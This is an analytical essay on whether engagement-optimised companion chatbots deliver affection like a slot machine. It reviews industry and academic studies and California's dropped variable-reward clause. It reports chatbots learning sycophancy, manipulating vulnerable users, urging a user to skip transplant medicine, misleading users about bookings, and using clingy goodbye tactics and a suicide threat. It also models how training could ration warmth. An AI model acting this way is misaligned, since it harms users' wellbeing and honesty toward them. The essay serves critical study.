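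Conversations were up to 70% longer with the reward model than with the same chatbot without it. Training the reward model on more data helped, as did having the chatbot write more drafts. Going from four drafts to sixteen added about 14% but took four times as much computing.

A thirty-day test on new users compared three reward models.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in thirty-day retention |
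|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the result is probably not just noise. Irvine and colleagues write in their abstract that the 70% gain in length "translates" into the 30% gain in retention, but the reward model behind the 30% gain lengthened conversations by only 17% in this test.

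The star ratings are more relevant to the slot-machine comparison. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two out of four stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and one that predicted at least three lengthened them by 9.8%. One that predicted all four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which wasn't statistically significant. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad replies matters more than favouring the best ones. A slot machine does the opposite, giving many losses and an occasional win. However, this wasn't a clean test of rare, outstanding replies, because users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated and may have given them to replies that were only satisfactory.

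When the engineers added one second to the wait for each reply, conversations got 3% shorter, and two seconds made them 6% shorter. These delays were fixed, unlike the random ones that some companion apps reportedly insert. But the result suggests that waiting itself shortens conversations, so random delays would lengthen them only if unpredictability had a larger effect in the other direction.

Chai Research later reported on its blog that the app was sending over 70 million replies a day. Users asked for a new version of about 20% of them and edited 3%, which the company took as a sign of serious frustration. The main goal was thirty-day retention, and a single message on day 30 was enough to count a user as retained. Retention tests are slow and can expose people to a bad chatbot for a month, so the engineers used conversation length as a stand-in for retention in most decisions, even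 though they had found a gap between the two measures.

The 20% figure also shows how often people use the regenerate button, the feature of ordinary chat that most resembles a slot machine. All three reward models in the thirty-day test cut the rate of regeneration requests by about 8%. So people need the button a little less after this kind of tuning, because more first replies are good enough.

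### Random switching between models

*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), also from Chai, describes the closest thing to a deliberately unpredictable companion. For each reply, the app picked one of three fairly small language models at random. Each model could see the whole conversation, including the other two models' replies, so the character stayed more or less coherent while its style shifted.

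Over thirty days, people spent more time with the blend than with any of the three models in it or with OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. The blend also had better retention than GPT-3.5. According to Chai Research's news page *AI Post Training*, blending improved retention by 30%.

Lu and colleagues' experiment can't show whether people stayed longer because the replies were varied or because the app chose a model at random before each one. The random choice fits the slot-machine view, but the three models also had different strengths, and Lu and colleagues think the blend did well because it combined them. A fairer test would compare random switching with an equally varied fixed rotation, in which the models take turns in a set order.

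There is also no sign that any of the three models tended to give unfriendly replies. Each had its own reward-model filter of the kind described above, so users received only replies that a filter had approved. Blending seems to have varied the style and quality of replies much more than their friendliness.

Chai has since moved on to reinforcement learning, which trains the chatbot itself on the reward scores. Chai reports on its news page that using ten times as much computing has kept producing improvements. One side effect, according to the description of MLST's *Blurring Reality*, a podcast episode that Chai sponsored, was that a chatbot trained for engagement began to end every message with a question. This is weak evidence because it comes from a summary of a promotional interview, but the claim is plausible because a question is an easy way to prompt another message.

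### Hearts at Meta

Meta ran a cleaner experiment on its Meta AI assistant, where users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to whether people kept using the assistant. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but Meta has enough users to collect many of them. People who gave hearts were more likely to still be active in their second week, even after adjustment for factors such as how much they used the assistant on the first day. This link was stronger for hearts than for thumbs-up reactions.

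The link between hearts and retention is only a correlation. People who already like the assistant may both give more hearts and keep using it, in which case getting them to give more hearts wouldn't improve retention.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart. The model gave higher scores to encouraging and emotional language. One high-scoring reply ended, "Take care of yourself and know you're loved." They then used reinforcement learning to train three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness and safety.

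| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Strong weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. With the strong weight, hearts rose from about one in 1,000 replies to one in 780, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. The moderate version's gain is less certain (p = 0.03), especially because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, when a single user could leave dozens of hearts.

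The most obvious change was in tone. Han and colleagues describe the trained versions as more positive and "bubbly", with more exclamation marks, and sentiment-classification software also rated them as more positive. Replies stayed about the same length. Among the assistant's ten most common uses, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Meta built this assistant for general use, so engagement training can make a chatbot more like a companion even when nobody designed it as one.

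The strongly weighted version also began to say things like "Bye! Sending Love!" when users weren't ending the conversation. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies that said goodbye had received a disproportionate share of hearts, and the training taught the chatbot to produce more of them. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and got a cheerful farewell each time. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

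That is almost the reverse of what Chai reportedly saw, and of the companion apps that send pleading messages when users say goodbye. The difference probably comes from which user behaviour the company records as engagement. Training favours replies that invite another message if the label depends on getting one, but favours replies that wrap up the conversation if people tend to give the label as they leave.

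Han and colleagues suspected that the farewells increased the number of hearts but reduced longer-term engagement. They didn't report whether people in the test talked for longer or came back more often, so the experiment shows that training for hearts makes a chatbot more affectionate and gets it more hearts, but not whether the extra affection reinforced use.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

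Meta has also described a much longer project, on characters that users create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 versions of the model behind them. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight more came between then and April 2025.

The team judged each new version by two engagement metrics, measured over a week. Breadth was the average share of days (or other short periods) on which a person used the characters. Depth was the average amount of use among people who used them at least once.

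Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved on the one before. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, from version 14, and 19.4% in depth, though the highest depth gain singled out in the detailed results is 18.2%, from version 11. Overall engagement rose steadily over the nine months, but Nie and colleagues caution that the new models don't account for all of the growth.

The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. Nie and colleagues also built models to predict whether users themselves would write again within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or leave written feedback. They used none of these models in the reinforcement learning, but the two that predicted writing again and thumbs-up helped rank the candidate replies that went into the training examples.

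Their reasons for this caution apply to anyone who trains on user behaviour:

- People often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs learns to give long answers instead of asking what the user meant.
- Thumbs-up reactions cluster at the ends of conversations, where there is a lot of thanking and flattery, so the model learns to flatter. This is the problem that produced the "bye" replies in the heart experiment.
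- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, attract a different proportion of positive reactions from others. The model can score well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring how good the reply is.
- A user who was already happy two messages ago tends to react well to whatever comes next, so the last reply gets credit it didn't earn.

Version 12 was trained too hard and overfit to the reward model. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65%. On the company's internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. With real users, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis than before. The team cut back on emojis in later versions and has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

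The emoji evidence suggests that a chatbot can be too friendly for people, and the month-long British trial found the same. A company that keeps measuring real engagement will probably make its chatbot less gushing than it could.

Still, replies generally became warmer. A language model judged about 45% of replies to be positive in tone in version 1, and 60% in version 15. Preachy replies became less common, and unnecessary refusals in real users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%. Refusals are one of the few ways a companion app fails to give users what they ask for, so reducing them makes the reinforcement schedule more continuous.

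We can't tell how much of the rise in positive tone came from pursuing engagement, because Nie and colleagues also set out to reduce refusals and lecturing, and the annotators' tastes shaped the tone.

### Pictures nobody asked for

The pictures sent by Meta's characters look a little like a variable reward. From version 9, users could ask a character for a picture, which raised breadth by 1.7% over text alone. From version 10, the model could also send one unprompted to liven up the conversation. Version 10 raised breadth by another 2.1%, and Nie and colleagues call the unprompted pictures its main source of engagement.

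Users now received a picture after some messages but not others, with no obvious rule. If they like the pictures enough to write more in the hope of getting them, this is close to a variable-ratio schedule. It is also the only case in these papers where a company added an unpredictable extra and use went up.

But the test compared having unprompted pictures with not having them, so pictures on a fixed schedule might have worked just as well. Users could also partly predict when a picture would come, because the model's timing was based on annotators' labels of where in a conversation one would fit. Version 10 included other improvements too, and the test lasted only a week, so novelty could explain a 2% gain. In any case, it was the pictures that varied, while the characters kept answering in words as before.

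### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become absurdly flattering, and the company withdrew the update within days. (The GPT-4o that people later grieved for was the model without this update.)

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer second account, it wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

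A small example shows how an extra reward can do this without anyone intending it. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs score gets weight w, the honest reply leads by

(1.0 + 0.2w) − (0.6 + 0.9w) = 0.4 − 0.7w

The honest reply gets the higher total reward as long as w is below about 0.57. Above that, training favours the flattering reply, even though the main reward hasn't changed and is still higher for the honest one. Several small changes that each add a little to the flattering reply's reward could have the same effect.

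The episode is weaker evidence about engagement training than Meta's heart experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Sycophancy also isn't quite the same as affection, since a chatbot can agree with everything a person says while keeping a businesslike tone. But both give the user something pleasant whatever they write, which is nearly the opposite of making people work for a reward.

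### Training on a metric and choosing by it

OpenAI used thumbs reactions both to help train the update and to help decide whether to release it. Before a launch, OpenAI runs A/B tests in which it tries a promising version on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs reactions, which of two replies they prefer, and how they use the product. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had noticed that the new model seemed slightly "off", but the company went ahead because the A/B test results were good.

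All four companies' projects with enough detail to compare had both steps, often with different measures.

| Case | What scored individual replies | What the company compared between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Chai, 2023 | Whether the user would keep writing and not ask for a new reply | Conversation length, then thirty-day retention |
| Meta AI, 2025 | Predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety | Hearts from users |
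| Meta's characters, 2024–25 | Mostly annotators' preferences | Breadth and depth of use over a week |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Thumbs reactions, alongside other rewards | Thumbs reactions, preferences and patterns of use |

Choosing between versions of a chatbot can shape its behavior even if no reward model is trained on retention. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, an online essay, compares this selection to a very simple form of reinforcement learning, in which good attempts change the model and bad ones don't. A company that releases an update only when retention goes up does the same with whole versions. Even if engineers don't design the updates to raise retention, the released ones will tend to raise it.

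The comparison is right about the direction, but the two processes differ greatly in how much they can teach a model. Eight yes-or-no release decisions carry at most eight bits of information. In the heart experiment, Han and colleagues ran roughly 10,000 training steps of 128 examples each, well over a million in total, and drew four candidate replies at a time. Training on that scale can teach a chatbot a detailed habit, such as saying goodbye too often, while a handful of release decisions can only select among habits the candidate models already have.

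In practice, engineers add more information by hand. When version 12 of Meta's characters did badly on the engagement metric, the team found that emojis were part of the problem and rewrote the annotators' instructions. The metric then influenced every later reply through people's judgement, though it was never part of the reward.

Choosing between versions with an A/B test is also more relevant to return rates, because the test measures them directly. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are hard to predict from a single reply, whereas an A/B test result reflects everything users experienced over days or weeks. So if one version happened to be warm only now and then, and this kept people coming back, a retention test could favour it even though every reward model in the table would have scored its colder replies lower.

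That is probably the easiest way for a company to end up with a variable schedule by accident. But a candidate would already need to have that pattern, and the training that produces the candidates makes that less likely.

### Why scoring single replies favours steady warmth

Suppose a warm reply scores w on average and a cold one scores c, and a share p of the chatbot's replies are warm. The average score is

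c + p(w − c)

If users or annotators prefer warm replies, a warm reply earns a higher reward than a cold one, and the average reward is highest when every reply is warm. Losses on a slot machine help keep the wins unpredictable. Cold replies from a chatbot might do the same for warm ones, making the user try harder to get the next one. But single-turn optimisation gives a cold reply no credit for its effect on later turns, so the reply only gets a lower score. Training that counted later turns might score it differently.

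In Meta's character training, Nie and colleagues took real conversations, cut them off at some point, and scored only the next reply. Chai's labels depended on slightly more of the conversation, since a reply could count as good only if the user sent at least a couple more messages. Requiring more than two brought no further benefit.

Warm replies may also lead to more warm replies within a conversation. In one of Meta's tests, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages and then exaggerated it. If affectionate language behaves like emojis, a conversation that starts out warm will tend to stay warm, which again makes the affection steadier.

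Real training never makes every reply warm. Companies also reward helpfulness and safety, and they often penalise a chatbot for drifting too far from the original model. Some characters are supposed to be rude. Even in version 15 of Meta's characters, about 40% of replies didn't have a positive tone. If only positive replies worked as reinforcers, the average wait for one would have fallen from about 2.2 replies to 1.7, making reinforcement more frequent but still intermittent. However, positive tone is a poor measure of affection. A sentiment classifier might well label "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful" as negative, even though it is a kind thing to say to someone whose dog has died.

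An average also can't show how warmth varies from reply to reply. It could rise because friendly replies replaced cold ones, or because a few replies became gushing while the rest stayed flat. The second pattern would be more like a slot machine's occasional payouts. Meta could check this by having the three versions it built for the heart experiment continue the same set of conversations, then scoring every reply for warmth to see whether cold replies became rarer as the weight on hearts went up.

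## What would training on session length and return rates add?

Training that scores a reply by what the user does over the following hours or days could teach a chatbot to ration affectionate replies, which scoring each reply on its own can't do. Whether it would do so depends on how people react to surprises, and the evidence on that is mixed. Such training could also reward behaviour that has little to do with schedules of reinforcement, such as pressing users to stay when they try to leave. Some companion apps already do this, though nobody has shown that training is the reason.

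### Why the horizon matters

Single-turn optimisation does not count a reply's effect on later turns, so it would favour warm replies even if an occasional cool one made the user keener for the rest of the week.

Long-horizon optimisation includes the later effects. If r₁ is the reward for the user's next message, r₂ the reward for the one after that, and so on, the training tries to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

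where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0, this is single-turn optimisation. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 messages later still counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

A company could train a chatbot on session length by rewarding it for every further message in the conversation, and on return rates by rewarding it for each day the user opens the app. Training on return rates requires a longer horizon, because a reply on Monday might affect whether someone comes back on Thursday, with dozens of other replies in between.

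Over a long enough horizon, a cool reply can increase total engagement even though it reduces engagement at first. This happens only if the user responds more strongly to the next warm replies, and the added engagement is greater than the initial loss.

### A toy model of rationed warmth

A simple model shows when that could happen. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Each reply is either warm (w = 1) or cool (w = 0). The user expects a level of warmth x, between 0 and 1, and adjusts it after each reply:

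new x = x + α(w − x)

Here α is how fast the user's expectation changes, and w − x is the surprise, called the prediction error in dopamine research. A user with an expectation of 0.7 gets a surprise of +0.3 from a warm reply and −0.7 from a cool one.

Suppose first that a surprise changes the user's chance of writing again in proportion to its size. Each surprise also moves the expectation by α times its size, so all the surprises together add up to

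(final x − initial x)/α

The total surprise depends only on where the expectation starts and ends. Rationing warmth produces good surprises, but also bad ones that cancel them out. For a new user who expects no warmth, a chatbot produces the largest possible total by being warm every time, which raises the expectation, x, from 0 to 1. A chatbot that is warm half the time produces about half as much.

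For rationing to pay, good surprises have to matter more than bad ones. Suppose a unit of good surprise raises the chance of writing again by D more than a unit of bad surprise lowers it. Suppose also that a warm reply adds b whatever the user expected. If the chatbot is warm at random with probability p, and α is small, the user's expectation settles near p. A share p of replies then bring a good surprise of 1 − p, and the rest bring a bad surprise of p. Both kinds average p(1 − p) per reply, so they cancel except for the extra weight D. The average gain per reply is

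bp + Dp(1 − p)

Steady warmth (p = 1) gives a gain of b. Rationing beats it only if D is greater than b, and the best rate of warmth is then

p = (b + D)/(2D)

With b = 0.02 and D = 0.05, the best rate is 0.7, which raises the chance of writing again by an average of 2.45 percentage points, compared with 2 points for steady warmth.

The same model shows how far into the future training has to count a reply's effects. Suppose a unit of bad surprise lowers the chance of writing again by 5 points and a unit of good surprise raises it by 10, so that D is still 0.05. For a user who has come to expect constant warmth, x = 1. Another warm reply raises the chance by 2 points and a cool one lowers it by 5, so the chance is 7 points lower after a cool reply than after a warm one.

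If α = 0.1, the cool reply also lowers the user's expectation to 0.9. The next warm reply is then worth 1 extra point, and each one after that is worth 10% less than the one before, so the total approaches 10. The chatbot recovers its 7 points only at the twelfth warm reply. Training that counted points over the next ten messages would therefore still favor steady warmth. If expectations changed a tenth as fast, recovering the loss would take 120 warm replies.

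Even when rationing warmth works, the best rate in this model never falls below one warm reply in two, unless warmth puts people off (a negative b). The slot machine that Haw tested paid out on only 39% of presses. At a warm-reply rate of 0.7, a user would get three cool replies in a row less than 3% of the time. This seems more like a moody friend than a companion that keeps people desperate for a kind word. But people in the month-long British trial found friendly chatbots less engaging as the weeks passed. If b shrinks as people tire of affection, rationing becomes more attractive.

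The model also doesn't require warmth to be random. With a small α, a repeating pattern of seven warm replies and three cool ones would work as well as random warmth, because this simplified user never notices the pattern. The chatbot would need to be unpredictable only if users noticed the pattern, as real people might, because a cool reply they expected wouldn't surprise them much.

Nobody knows whether D is greater than b for affection. The experiment in which women preferred men who might or might not like them suggests that it could be, while the later studies in which uncertainty reduced attraction suggest the reverse. People also often react more strongly to losses than to equal gains, which would make D negative. The model also assumes that the user stays, but if a cool reply sends them to a rival app, there is no later engagement to make up for it.

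A company wouldn't need to settle this question before training. The model would produce both warm and cool replies, and long-horizon optimisation would reinforce whatever brought people back. This could lead to a way of rationing warmth that no designer had thought of.

### Optimisers that learned to steer people

Experiments with simple games show that this kind of optimisation can find reward schedules that change people's choices. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people who had repeatedly chosen between two options. They then used reinforcement learning to train an "adversary", a second program that decided when each option would give a reward.

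The adversary's goal was to make the simulated people choose one option, the target, as often as possible over 100 choices. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, so it couldn't give the target more rewards. When 157 real people then played against it, they chose the target 70% of the time.

In simulations, the adversary began by rewarding every choice of the target option. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary rewarded those choices only some of the time. It assigned the other option's rewards mostly when the player was unlikely to choose that option. If the player did choose it, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

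Ferster and Skinner trained their pigeons in much the same way, starting with frequent food and then making it scarcer. Nobody had programmed the adversary to do this. It made rewards scarcer because it had only 25 to give and needed to save some for later. According to Dezfouli and colleagues, this barely affected which option the player was likely to choose, so the experiment doesn't show that intermittent rewards held people better than continuous ones would have.

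A chatbot has no such limit, because a warm reply costs the company no more than a cool one. A limit would have to come from something else, such as the company charging for affection.

In another of their experiments, people played ten rounds of a trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could hand any share of it to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that share, and the adversary decided how much to give back. An adversary trained on one round at a time would gain nothing by giving money back. One trained to maximize its winnings over all ten rounds began with high repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. Another adversary, trained to equalize the two players' winnings, repaid more and narrowed the gap between them.

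In this game, training over the longer horizon led the program to repay more at first and less later. A companion that was warm to new users and cooler to committed ones would be doing something similar. But repaying money cost the program something in every round, while a warm reply usually helps a chatbot straight away.

The game with two options came from a competition that Ohad Dan and Yonatan Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). They wanted to know whether mathematical models or psychological intuition would be better at biasing people's decisions. In their simulations, a schedule optimised for an accurate model of the player drew 64% of choices to the target, compared with 55% for a schedule based on intuition. A schedule optimised for the wrong model drew only 53%, so optimisation can do worse than intuition when the model of the player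 is wrong.

Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) concluded from the competition, in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, that quantitative models were the most successful approach. But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their entry, based on a psychological hunch, beat all the others. The findings probably differ because the winning algorithm responded to each player's choices, while the first paper's conclusion seems to be about schedules that competitors fixed in advance.

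The algorithm was based on a hunch that people like regularity. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, every fourth and every fifth, before rewarding it more often again. If the player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they had committed to the target again. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, about the same as with the trained adversary.

Those who split their choices fairly evenly between the two options won 28 rewards on average, and the rest won 24.6.

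The most successful entry was close to a fixed-ratio schedule with a slowly rising requirement, which fits poorly with the slot-machine comparison. But Shani-Narkiss and colleagues didn't test a version that gave the same rewards at random, so we can't tell how much the regularity contributed. Players who stuck with the target also missed rewards on the other side, which made the target look better than it was.

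Optimising for retention might therefore produce something regular, such as a good-night ritual that grows a little longer each week. However, these experiments all lasted only minutes and paid people in cents, and picking an option on a screen is very different from returning to a companion for months.

### Why return rates are hard to train on

Companies can train software on return rates, at least for recommending videos. In 2023, Qingpeng Cai and colleagues at the Chinese video company Kuaishou described a recommender they had trained with reinforcement learning to shorten the time before people next opened the app. Retention improved in live tests, and the company adopted the system. The recommender may have brought people back by choosing better videos, so the result isn't evidence that it had learned a variable schedule.

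Doing the same with a chatbot is harder because, as Meta's researchers pointed out, it is difficult to link retention to single replies. Someone who sends 40 messages a day for 30 days gets 1,200 replies. At the end, the company learns only whether that person is still active, and has to work out which replies helped. Exams, holidays and new relationships also affect whether people stay active.

The effects may also be small. Suppose rationing warmth raised thirty-day retention from 20% to 20.45%. A company would need about 124,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large app has that many users, so it could compare two finished versions of its chatbot. Training a chatbot to choose which replies should be less warm would take far more information.

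Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran into a related problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they trained chatbots on the reactions of simulated users. When they credited replies with what happened up to ten steps later, training became unstable, and the chatbots didn't become much more harmful than those trained over one or two steps. The researchers attribute this to their training method, and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

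Developers have since become much better at training models on long tasks such as programming, where software can often check the result within minutes. Retention is harder to train on because it takes weeks to measure, and a user who has left can't repeat the same conversation with a slightly different chatbot.

A company could get around the delay as Dezfouli and colleagues did, by training a model of its users and then training the chatbot on simulated conversations with it. A month of simulated conversation can take minutes. But the simulation would be least reliable on the most important question, how people react to rationed warmth. If a company's chatbots have always been warm, its records contain little about this, and the simulated users' reactions would be mostly guesswork. A simulation that overestimated D would train the chatbot to be cool even though coolness drove real people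 away.

If rationing didn't work on real people, the company would probably discover this in an A/B test and drop that version. Rationing would therefore reach users only if the training produced it and it worked on them.

### Finding the users who respond

Averages can hide what a chatbot does to a minority of users. In their main experiments, Williams and colleagues started with Llama 3, a safety-trained model from Meta, and repeatedly trained it on conversations that simulated users had rated highly or poorly. In one setting, the simulated users asked for advice about problems such as drug use or anger. Most preferred good advice, but 2% gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged their worst impulses.

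The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart and behaved badly only with the 2%. Its memory of past conversations included signs of each user's character. In one pair of examples, a chef called Mateo wanted help because he kept shouting at his staff and his wife. When the memory described him as independent, the chatbot praised his honesty and suggested looking for the causes of his anger. When it described him as gullible, the chatbot told him his staff and family were to blame and that he should dominate them.

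In another setting, a chatbot trained with even a very short horizon learned to encourage users to skip a daily medicine that prevents the rejection of a transplanted organ. Simulated users who asked about skipping it, and then did, had a pleasant day and could rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. Training credited the chatbot's advice for the good mood that followed, but did not count the danger to the transplant because it came too late.

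The usual safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out bad conversations stopped a booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the harmful behavior. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot's scores on these tests were no different from the original's.

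The users were simulated, with tastes the researchers had chosen, and the training used ratings, not session length or return rates. The experiment shows what such training can produce if some users are vulnerable, but not how many real people are like them. Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, but a handful of cases can't show that the training was responsible.

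Companion apps may be especially prone to this problem, because remembering the user is part of what they sell. A chatbot could also learn a different reward schedule for each person. In the toy model, rationing warmth works better than constant warmth only for people whose D is greater than b. If this were true of 2% of users, a well-trained chatbot would be warm 70% of the time with them and always warm with everyone else. Overall, 99.4% of its replies would be warm. An audit that pooled everyone's conversations would find almost continuous reinforcement and miss the people on an intermittent schedule.

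### Holding on at goodbye

Training on session length would also reward a chatbot for keeping people talking after they have decided to leave, regardless of how often it is affectionate. De Freitas and colleagues measured how often apps do this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, which also reported the 14-fold increase in engagement mentioned earlier. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps, and recorded how the app replied when the user said goodbye.

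In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to a goodbye used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of them. Each goodbye came after only four exchanges, so the tactics appeared before a bond had developed.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people in the 15-minute chats described earlier. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an imaginary app that sent it.

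| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Further messages sent, on average | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint of something to come | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 60 |
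| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 70 |

(The people who rated their intention to quit saw a blunter neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now.")

The 14-fold figure comes from the second row. It sounds large because people who got a neutral reply wrote hardly anything more. In absolute terms, the hint added about three messages and 80 seconds.

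Training on session length would favour all five tactics, while training on return rates might keep only some of them. Restraint, pressure and neediness made people say they were more inclined to quit, but the hint and "leaving already?" made no clear difference. Training on return rates could therefore make a chatbot less clingy, but it could also make its tactics harder to notice, because people hardly minded the one that worked best. This assumes that people would act on their stated intentions, which the experiment didn't test because nobody in it had an app to quit.

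Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five tactics. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increase. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, including one who reassured the companion that it had been "more than enough".

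An engagement metric counts an angry or polite message the same as an eager one, so training on it could reward a chatbot for annoying people, at least until they stopped coming back.

The hint comes closest to a variable reward, since the user can't know whether the "one more thing" will be worth hearing. If a companion used the line every night and only sometimes had something good to say, it would reinforce staying intermittently. The researchers didn't test repeated use, but the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, which suggests it depends more on curiosity than on attachment.

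De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps' tactics came from engagement training, the developers' instructions or a side effect of other training. The tactics could also come from the novels and scripts that chatbots learn from, in which lovers often beg each other to stay. The apps' rates don't point clearly to engagement training. Chai, which has described its engagement training in detail, had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics, and Meta's heart-trained assistant became too quick to say goodbye. But the apps differ in so many ways that this comparison can't rule out engagement training either.

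### Companions that resist a break-up

The same uncertainty applies to companions that act clingy over months. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their conversations. Some used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and others general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

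Some users' companions often ended messages with a question, so conversations had no natural stopping point. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved it. Another got jealous notifications from her companion while she was visiting her human boyfriend. When a third tried to end the relationship because her companion was possessive and insulting, it threatened to kill itself. The threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

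Training on session length could easily reward the constant questions. Training on return rates might reward the jealous notifications if they brought people back, but it would be less likely to reward the suicide threat, which frightened at least this user away. That companion was also based on a book character with a mental illness, so its behaviour may have come from the character.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that the platforms design companions to hold on to users. But they saw only what the companions wrote, so they couldn't tell whether the behavior came from training, instructions or role-play. Their sample was also small, and they approached some participants because those people had already posted about their experiences online.

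One participant's companion did withhold affection. When she argued with her AI boyfriend on an app called BIMOBIMO, he would block her, and she had to work to win him back. The app allowed a limited number of free messages a day, and arguments used them up quickly, after which she had to pay for more.

This case resembles a slot machine more than the others do, because the affection stopped, getting it back took an uncertain number of messages, and each message eventually cost money. Charging by the message also supplies the limit on affection that was missing from the comparison with Dezfouli's adversary, since the app earns more when affection takes more messages to get. Training such an app on revenue over several weeks could reward quarrels that single-turn optimisation would avoid. But we can't tell from one user's account whether the company planned the quarrels, training produced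 them, or the character was just playing a sulky boyfriend.

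## What would laws against variable rewards in companion AI cover?

A ban on unpredictable rewards alone would miss most affectionate replies, because companions are warm nearly every time. California lawmakers drafted such a ban in 2025 but removed it before their bill passed. Oregon's 2026 law still mentions a variable schedule, but whether it applies depends mainly on why a company offers rewards and hardly at all on when they arrive. The law can therefore cover steady affection, but it is much harder to apply when a pattern of affection resulted from training and nobody planned it.

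### The clause California dropped

The first version of California's Senate Bill 243 required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving minors rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", according to the drafts on CalMatters' website. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 243* (2025) dates that version to 30 January 2025. The first half of the quoted phrase describes interval schedules and the second half ratio schedules, so the drafter had probably read some psychology. The same sentence also covered "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", whether or not chance was involved.

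In late March, lawmakers extended the clause from minors to all users. It was still in the bill on 3 July, but on 4 September they struck out the whole sentence. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October has no rule about rewards or engagement (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025).

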